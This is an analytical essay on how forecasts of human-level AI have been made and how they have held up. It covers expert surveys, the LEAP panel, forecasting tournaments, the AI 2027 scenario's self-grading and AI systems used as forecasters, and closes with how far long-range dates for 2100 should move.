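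Respondents may also have read FAOL as a question about when employers will replace people, even though the survey explicitly excluded adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. If professional analysts can read the question this way, busy respondents probably did too.

Respondents to the 2016 survey expected machines to be able to do the job of an AI researcher in about 2104, more than 40 years after they expected machines to be able to do every task. Holden Karnofsky concluded that the respondents "weren't thinking very hard." That criticism may be unfair to any one respondent, since different people answered the two questions, but as a group they clearly had no settled view.

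Changing the wording of the question moved the date by 69 years and changing its form moved it by 17, while a year of rapid AI progress moved it by 13. A forecaster who quotes only 2047 is therefore relying heavily on how AI Impacts asked the question. The change between surveys is better evidence, because AI Impacts kept the wording the same and both dates moved earlier.

### A combined estimate of 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103

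Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 answers. Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two attempts to ask the same thing and combines them, partly because the media had reported the earlier HLMI dates far more widely. The table compares the result with the original method. (Adamczewski's version of that method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

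| Estimate | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski also takes the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. The two can differ widely when opinion is split. If five people give chances of 0, 0, 5, 90 and 100 percent, the mean is 39 percent and the median is 5. Opinion on FAOL was split this way for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster of respondents giving probabilities near zero and another near 100 percent.

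Neither way of averaging is clearly right. Using the median changes the numbers a lot, but Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. There is a better case for replacing the gamma curve that Grace and colleagues use. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. One person gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. More flexible curves fix this but barely change the overall result.

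The table also helps explain why the FAOL date can move by 48 years from one year to the next. With the original method, the chance of FAOL rises by 30 percentage points between 2051 and 2110, then takes more than 700 years to rise by another 30. When the curve is this flat, a change of a few percentage points can move the 50 percent date by decades. Respondents' forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had their predicted dates move earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year.

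Adamczewski advises against quoting any single year and suggests giving two points instead, such as 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. Even two points don't show how widely the experts disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them gave less than a 1 percent chance and another quarter gave more than 60 percent. The researchers may not realize how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44 percent said "not much" and only 10 percent said "a lot."

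### The Millennium Prize miss

Researchers can't yet check the dates for HLMI, but AI Impacts also asked about 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year. Respondents expected most of the tasks to become feasible within ten years. These are some of the slower ones, with the years that the 2023 answers imply:

| Task | Expected wait | Year |
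|---|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 years | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 years | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 years | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years | 2050 |

The last of these is the clearest miss. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for solving such a problem was about 2054, a wait of about 29 years and slightly later than the forecast from the year before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this forecast with what happened. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published the first AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations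 of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reported, followed in November.

A median date means that the event is as likely to come before it as after it, so an early arrival does not by itself make the forecast wrong. The problem is how early the event came. Someone who expected a 50 percent chance by 2054, with the same risk every year, would have given about a 4 percent chance by September 2026. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

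People who followed AI closely did not do much better. Todd gave a 7 percent chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Experts in a different survey, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), came closer. They gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

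It is less clear how far this miss should move the HLMI date. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, whereas HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the task that takes longest. AI could master mathematics decades earlier than forecast and still learn to wire a house on time or late. The selection is also one-sided, because AI may already have done a task that respondents expected by 2033, but it can't miss that date until 2033 has passed.

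But the miss does show that many researchers were wrong about which work is hard for AI. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 which occupations machines would take over last, the most common group of answers was "Computer and Mathematical." Researchers may also have misjudged how hard AI research is to automate. The 2016 survey's forecast for automating that occupation was 2104, while Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027. They may be wrong too, but the 2104 date now looks hard to defend.

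### A forecast of what a panel will agree on

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems by returning to the same people. Each month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth survey wave, from April and May 2026.

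In that wave, AGI meant a commercially available AI that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that such an AI exists, rather than the chance that it will exist. The median expert said 80 percent. If that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

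The year 2050 is therefore not when experts see an even chance of AGI. It assumes that the panel will agree at some point before 2100, which they consider only 80 percent likely. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the overall chance:

| By the year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
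| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057, seven years after the headline date. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them all.

Asking about agreement lets the institute settle the question with a vote. Experts could otherwise argue for years about whether AI had met such a broad definition. But the answers depend on the panel as well as on AI. AGI might exist for several years before most panelists accept that it does, or they might accept it too early. For a date near 2100, forecasters also have to guess the votes of panelists who mostly haven't been born.

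This wording is easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The institute first presented this as a 23 percent probability of the scenario and corrected it after criticism. A panelist could be certain that progress would not be rapid and still expect 23 percent of the others to say that it had been.

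LEAP's date for AGI is 2050, or 2057 without the condition, which is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047 for HLMI. The dates are hard to reconcile because LEAP's definition is much easier to meet, since it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's panel also answered after two and a half more years of fast progress. The delay before a panel agrees could explain some of the difference, as could the different mix of experts and ways of averaging. Adamczewski's date of 2073 fits LEAP's better, which suggests that the method of averaging matters a lot.

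### Average scores on the Technological Richter Scale

LEAP also asks where AI will stand on the Technological Richter Scale, which has ten levels, so the answers come close to a real fixed-scale forecast. Nate Silver, a writer on forecasting, devised the scale and gave its upper levels these examples:

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
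| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

Panelists gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040. In spring 2026, experts on average gave 35 percent to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, which leaves 30 percent for level 7 or below. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

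The institute also calculated how the expected level had changed for each person who had answered the same question nine months earlier. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Among the experts and superforecasters, 74 percent stayed within one level of their first answer, 15 percent rose by more than a level and 11 percent fell by more than a level.

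Both figures are forecasts for 2040, so the rise of 0.2 levels in nine months is a change of opinion about that year, not an advance in AI, and extending it to 2100 would be meaningless.

The mean also assumes that the levels are equally far apart, although they are only ranks. On that assumption, electricity lies exactly halfway between credit cards and agriculture. Suppose instead that each level has ten times the impact of the one below, much as each step on the earthquake scale means ten times the ground motion. The experts' average impact would then be:

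0.35 × 10⁸ + 0.24 × 10⁹ + 0.11 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁹

That corresponds to about level 9.1, and four-fifths of it comes from the 11 percent chance of level 10. The same answers put AI near electricity under one assumption and slightly above agriculture under the other. Experts also gave a 70 percent chance to level 8 or higher and a 35 percent chance to level 9 or higher, but these figures depend only on the order of the levels, so they hold whatever the distances between levels are.

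Even with equal steps, the scale would be a poor way to forecast ability because it measures impact, which also depends on how many people use AI, what it costs and what governments allow. A very capable AI that its developer keeps private might rank far below a modest one that everybody uses. A panel could also raise its forecast because companies are adopting AI faster, even if it expects the same abilities as before.

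### The chance of human-level AI by 2100

We can get a probability for 2100 from most of these sources, but not a score. In 2021, for example, Karnofsky gave "transformative AI" a more than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He meant AI powerful enough to create a "qualitatively different future," in particular AI that can automate all the human work that advances science and technology.

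Karnofsky decided against extrapolating how impressive AI is because he saw no way to measure it that experts would accept. He preferred trends in things people can measure, such as the size and cost of AI models. He compared AI to water heating on a stove, which doesn't bubble at 150°F but predictably will at 212°F. Nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI, so his method still needs a guess about how much computing power is enough.

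| Forecast | What has to happen | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | HLMI is feasible | about 70% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI exists | about 67% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | HLMI is feasible | a little under 80% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | FAOL is feasible | a little under 50% |
| Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey | HLMI or FAOL is feasible | a little under 80% |
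| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% |

Apart from FAOL, the answers range only from 67 to 80 percent, which is surprisingly close given how much the definitions and dates differ. But the six estimates are not independent, since three come from the same 2023 survey, and Karnofsky knew the 2016 results and noted that they matched his own. The agreement is also weak evidence about timing, because most of the forecasters put a large share of the probability before 2060. None of the forecasts supports a steady rise that reaches the top of the scale in 2100 itself.

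Nobody can check whether 80 percent is too high or too low. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts on which to test calibration, and they advise decision-makers to use the existing forecasts to structure scenarios. With Adamczewski's figures, a planner could prepare for three scenarios: full automation becomes feasible before 2048 (about a 20 percent chance), between 2048 and 2103 (60 percent), or later (20 percent). A pension system for people born today would have to work in all three. The Millennium Prize miss is a reason to give the first scenario more than a 20 percent chance.

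## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Many short-term forecasts about AI can now be checked, though forecasts for 2100 can't be for decades. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. Forecasts of what people would do with AI were too high in some cases and too low in others.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about risks to humanity by 2100, and tried to persuade one another. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

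By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved on four measures.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
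| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, the hardest mathematics contest for high school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

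These forecasters overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

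Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants were no more accurate than two rules that require no insight: predicting no change, and predicting that the trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there is only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

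The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on such questions. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives an example of how such a record can mislead. Suppose a worldwide catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, so that one comes every 50 years on average. A forecaster who says 0 percent every year has a perfect record until it happens, while one who correctly says 2 percent scores slightly worse. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the better forecaster pulls ahead only then, with a total Brier score of 0.98 against 1.00, where lower is better.

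The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose views about 2100 to trust. It split the participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. Participants who gave high odds of an AI catastrophe had been about as accurate about the near future as those who gave low odds.

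This is a weak test, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and the participants differed little in skill. Still, it removes the easiest way to choose between long-range forecasts. The choice matters because good short-term forecasters disagree about AI. Sempere points out that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected much more change from AI than the superforecasters in the institute's tournament did, so an organizer can change the result by choosing whom to invite.

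### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

LEAP, a monthly expert panel, began in 2025, after the release of ChatGPT, and its white paper lists 339 experts. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he joined the panel that August. In October 2026, he scored his own forecasts and other people's against what had happened.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
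|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task time horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, per year | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
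| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel. He expected AI to score 97 percent in 2030, and it came close more than three years early. At the end of 2025, the best score was 40 percent, already higher than his forecast for the end of 2026.

The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro went out of date even faster. In a survey run from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent on the benchmark's hard problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

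That result was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader commented that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four leading models had earlier solved one each, for a total of three different problems. The benchmark also changes its problems over time, which may be why Todd's figure for the end of 2025 is 53 percent and the institute's is 33 percent. On either figure, models reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 within a few weeks.

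The experts' forecasts also varied more than the median suggests. A quarter of the superforecasters on the panel expected a score of at least 60 percent by 2030.

Todd counts three of his formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as misses, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred. The only forecast that may have been too optimistic was for revenue, where his median forecast was $225 billion a year for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

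### A survey that got the test scores right

Not all forecasts were too slow. Before 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected forecasts of the year's AI progress from 421 readers. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

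| Measure | Before | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, per year | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
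| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some respondents had an advantage because, around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the FrontierMath record from 2 to 24 percent. But Todd had that information too, and more than half a year of further results, when he forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026.

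Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the test scores about as well as those who expected it sooner, or slightly better, so believing that it is near does not seem to be what made these forecasts good. Someone who doubts that the tests measure what matters can expect scores to rise sharply and still think human-level AI is far off.

Some respondents also forecast an RE-Bench score above 1.82, which is the average of the maximum scores on its seven tasks. Epoch AI suspects they never considered the limit.

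### AI 2027 after 20 months

The most detailed public forecast of the period is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might go from clumsy assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027, and it includes many numbers so that people can check it.

The group grades itself by comparing the pace of real events with the pace of the story. At a pace of 80 percent, ten months of events in the story take twelve and a half months in the world. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first put the pace at about 65 percent, then raised it to about 75 percent when more data came in. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. At that pace, an event the story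 places in April 2027 would happen between the middle of 2027 and early 2028.

The average hides large differences:

- **Software tests:** The story had AI at 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's reached about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. Todd notes that the story gives the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.
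- **Company value:** In the story, AI companies were worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.
- **Public attention:** This was the group's largest error. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase in concern about AI.

The group had plenty of room for judgment in grading its own predictions, and it is open about where it used that judgment. Its original chart of task time horizons contained a mistake. AI was moving at 66 percent of the story's pace when measured against the line on that chart, but at 104 percent when measured against the line the group says its model should have produced. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also dropped some older predictions from the average, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. Some of the rise from 65 percent may come from that choice, because progress on SWE-bench, one of those benchmarks, had been slower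 than forecast.

The speedup of AI research by AI was one of the slowest measures and has since become the fastest. In February, the group judged that AI was speeding up this research less than it did in the story by that date. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speedup was five months ahead of the story, though METR's own range for it is wide.

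The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later, so a pace below 100 percent of the story's does not mean that their forecasts were too early. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, which will prove too late if progress continues at even 70 percent of the story's pace.

### Predictions that came too early

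In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists." The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is a shortage. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as a miss based on employment, although Hinton's words were about skill. Software might read certain scans better than a doctor without replacing the doctor, who also examines patients, talks to colleagues and takes responsibility for the result.

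Self-driving cars have a similar history. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in part of Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car. Waymo began selling rides without a driver in 2020, but only in the Phoenix area and with far fewer than a million cars.

The Ledger lists three more misses, all of them forecasts for 2025 by company leaders. Musk predicted AI smarter than any human, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. Only one of the Ledger's five settled forecasts came true. Two AI risk researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, bet on whether AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky won by betting that it would.

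A success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the site picks the most prominent predictions and five is a tiny sample. The rate also doesn't distinguish near misses from wild ones. Todd looked at how late the leaders' predictions were and found them only a little too optimistic. He thinks anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

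*2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026. McLau's hyped prediction was therefore nine months too early, while the sober date of about 2054 from AI Impacts' survey was 28 years too late.

### Test scores and use in the world

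Hinton, Musk and Altman predicted changes in jobs and products, while the forecasts that proved far too slow were mostly about test scores. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, has said that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as the skeptics expect.

Forecasts that AI would affect the economy slowly have been right so far. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and most forecasters agreed. Neither output nor employment has yet changed much because of AI.

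Revenue does not fit Patel's pattern, since even the enthusiasts who answered the AI Digest survey guessed about half of the true figure. Part of their error came from the outdated starting figure the survey gave them for OpenAI. But tripling the correct total for OpenAI and Anthropic, $6.4 billion, in line with their most optimistic annual growth rate, would still have given only $19.2 billion, compared with actual revenue of $30.4 billion.

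AI revenue could grow quickly without much effect on the overall economy because it started so small. By late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $105 billion a year, less than 0.1 percent of world output, so a forecaster could badly misjudge AI companies' revenue and still forecast GDP correctly.

A panel rating AI on a fixed scale would have raised its score sharply in 2026 if it judged by mathematics, but hardly at all if it judged by employment. Forecasts of AI use have less of a track record. LEAP's median expert expects AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, about four times the 2025 level, but that forecast cannot be scored for another four years.

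### Why forecasters were too slow

Todd blames his early misses partly on giving too much weight to an old trend. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but when he made his forecasts, nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then continued at the faster pace.

LEAP's forecasts of task time horizons look like the same mistake. Panelists in the April and May 2026 survey started from a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80 percent success. That horizon would reach 3.7 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every 196.5 days, METR's average since 2019, and 5.8 hours if it doubled every 130.8 days, the average since 2023. (METR measured both rates at 50 percent success, so this assumes that the two horizons grow at the same rate.) The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, close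 to the trend since 2019. Todd forecast 6 hours, close to the trend since 2023. METR had already published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Many forecasters also treat equal percentage-point gains on a benchmark as equal gains in capability. Todd says he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. On the S-curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, those two rises take 0.71 and 0.81 units of capability, while a rise from 10 to 12 percent takes only 0.20. Progress therefore looks slow while scores are low, then appears to speed up suddenly.

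Using an S-curve instead of a straight line would have helped forecast FrontierMath scores, but only with the right starting point. The best score rose from 2 percent before o3 to 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. A straight line through those two scores gives 70 percent for September 2026, while an S-curve gives 91 percent, close to the actual 94. If the forecaster instead starts from o3's 24 percent, the straight line gives 53 percent and the S-curve 55. Both are far too low, so the shape of the curve can't be the whole explanation, and progress must also have sped up.

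Forecasters probably also underestimated AI progress because their experience came from slower fields. Sempere suggests that they had adapted to decades of fairly slow technological change. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about politics and world events, where it is usually right to predict that a change won't happen this year. That would explain why they gave the AI results in the 2022 tournament less than half the probability that the experts did. It doesn't explain why the same people expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture. For those questions, they may have relied on company plans and government targets, which don't exist for AI benchmarks.

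Some forecasters didn't use the trend. Of the people who explained their low forecasts for Cybench, several said only that the test looked hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would attract unwelcome attention.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation has a more basic problem than choosing the wrong trend. It works for tasks that AI can already do a little, but tasks that AI can't do at all have no trend to extend, and people tend to imagine the future as today's AI with fewer mistakes. Erdil's example is a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng listing what AI could do. The table does not mention answering questions, writing programs, making images or doing mathematics, which were the main uses of AI nine years later.

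The economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years is, in Erdil's view, a current case of this error. The calculation goes roughly as follows. Language models could affect 20 percent of work, measured by wages, and automating it would pay off in 23 percent of those cases, which leaves 4.6 percent of work. On that work, costs fall by 15 percent, so the same money buys about 17.6 percent more:

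0.20 × 0.23 × 0.176 ≈ 0.8 percent

Erdil accepts Acemoglu's estimate for the economic effects of slightly better chatbots. He objects that all its numbers describe AI in 2024, and that most of the economic value will come from tasks AI could not yet do. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs to 2034. The lack of large economic effects so far fits both forecasts, since Erdil expected it to take time before AI could do those tasks.

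Erdil's alternative is to reason from what a task requires. The human brain shows that a learning system can do everything people do with a certain amount of computing, so the missing piece is the right algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations. Suppose people will need somewhere between the number of operations they have already used, perhaps 10^30, and 10^45 to find one, with each tenfold step equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would then cover 3 of the 15 steps, giving a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm by that year. Erdil halves this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the reasoning, then says the true figure should be higher because better hardware can make up for a worse algorithm. The estimate isn't anchored to current abilities, but it depends heavily on the assumption that all the steps are equally likely, which nobody can check.

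### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters may avoid the habits of human forecasters. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The program sets what the model searches for, when it hands work to copies of itself and how it combines their answers.

Claims that such systems match the best human forecasters go back to 2024, but the early claims were based on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes these claims as unreliable because an AI may have picked up the answer from its training data or from a web page with the wrong date. A fair test uses questions whose outcomes are not yet known.

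Metaculus runs one in which a team of its ten best AI forecasters competes against ten human professionals. The AI team's average score per question, compared with the professionals', was:

| Season | AI team's score (0 = equal) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
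| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Individual professionals still took the top four places. Anyone who drew a line through the first four scores would have forecast that AI would fall further behind, although those scores were noisy.

A longer trend line gave a more accurate forecast. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated the improvement of AI models on ForecastBench, its own test, and projected that they would equal superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026, about four months before the projected date, that the models had probably reached that level.

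AI systems have not been better than people at forecasting AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work in other fields keep underestimating its progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published a solution to one within months. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, adds that some experts see no anomaly, since good forecasters sometimes give low odds to things that happen, and a few surprises in one field don't prove that their method is broken.

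Conditional questions are another reason not to rely on AI forecasters for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI forecasters have improved but still trail the best superforecasters. A forecast for 2100 depends largely on conditions such as whether governments restrict AI and whether chip production keeps growing.

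### Whether to move the dates for 2100 earlier

If AI keeps moving faster than forecasters expect, it isn't clear how much earlier long-range forecasts should be, because the errors can be turned into a correction in more than one way. In the second half of 2025, Todd expected AI to need about five years to nearly master FrontierMath, and it needed about one. Subtracting the four-year error would move a forecast of 2100 to 2096. Dividing by five instead would shorten the 74 years between 2026 and 2100 to about 15, which gives 2041. One year of data can't show which correction is right, and a correction based on the record of AI 2027 would move that scenario's dates later rather than earlier.

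The misses are also correlated, so it may be more accurate to count them as one large surprise than as a dozen separate ones. The probabilities that superforecasters gave to the four AI results in the 2022 tournament multiply to about 1 in 32,000, which would be very strong evidence of bias if the results were independent. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so a forecaster who was wrong about that would be wrong on all of them. The same holds for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks, which the same few reasoning models mastered within about two years.

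The surprise at how quickly AI has progressed also comes from one short period. Forecasters in the 1960s expected AI too soon, and a rule of moving every forecast earlier would have made their dates worse. The record since 2022 doesn't include a period when funding for AI ran short or a government stopped a training run.

The choice of questions also affects the record. Organizers like benchmarks because they are easy to score, but benchmarks favor work with answers a computer can check, which is where AI has improved most. Forecasts about radiologists and robotaxis erred in the other direction, expecting change too soon. Any correction to a forecast date for AI that can do every job should give those forecasts some weight too, because the date depends on the slowest tasks.

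The record does support smaller changes. Forecasts for the next few years of mathematics and programming should start from the recent trend and use an S-curve where the score is a percentage. Ranges should also be wider. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) asked people for 90 percent confidence ranges for questions about AI in 2027. On its example question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right. Widening a range adds probability to early dates without taking it away from late ones.

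Faster progress matters less for the chance that human-level AI arrives before 2100 than for the date it arrives. Most forecasters already put that chance at 67 to 80 percent. The remaining probability mostly reflects the possibility that something blocks AI for a very long time, and a high score on a mathematics test is weak evidence about whether that will happen.

The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. If he has not, both groups' Brier scores will be within 0.01 of zero, a perfect score. If he has, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83.
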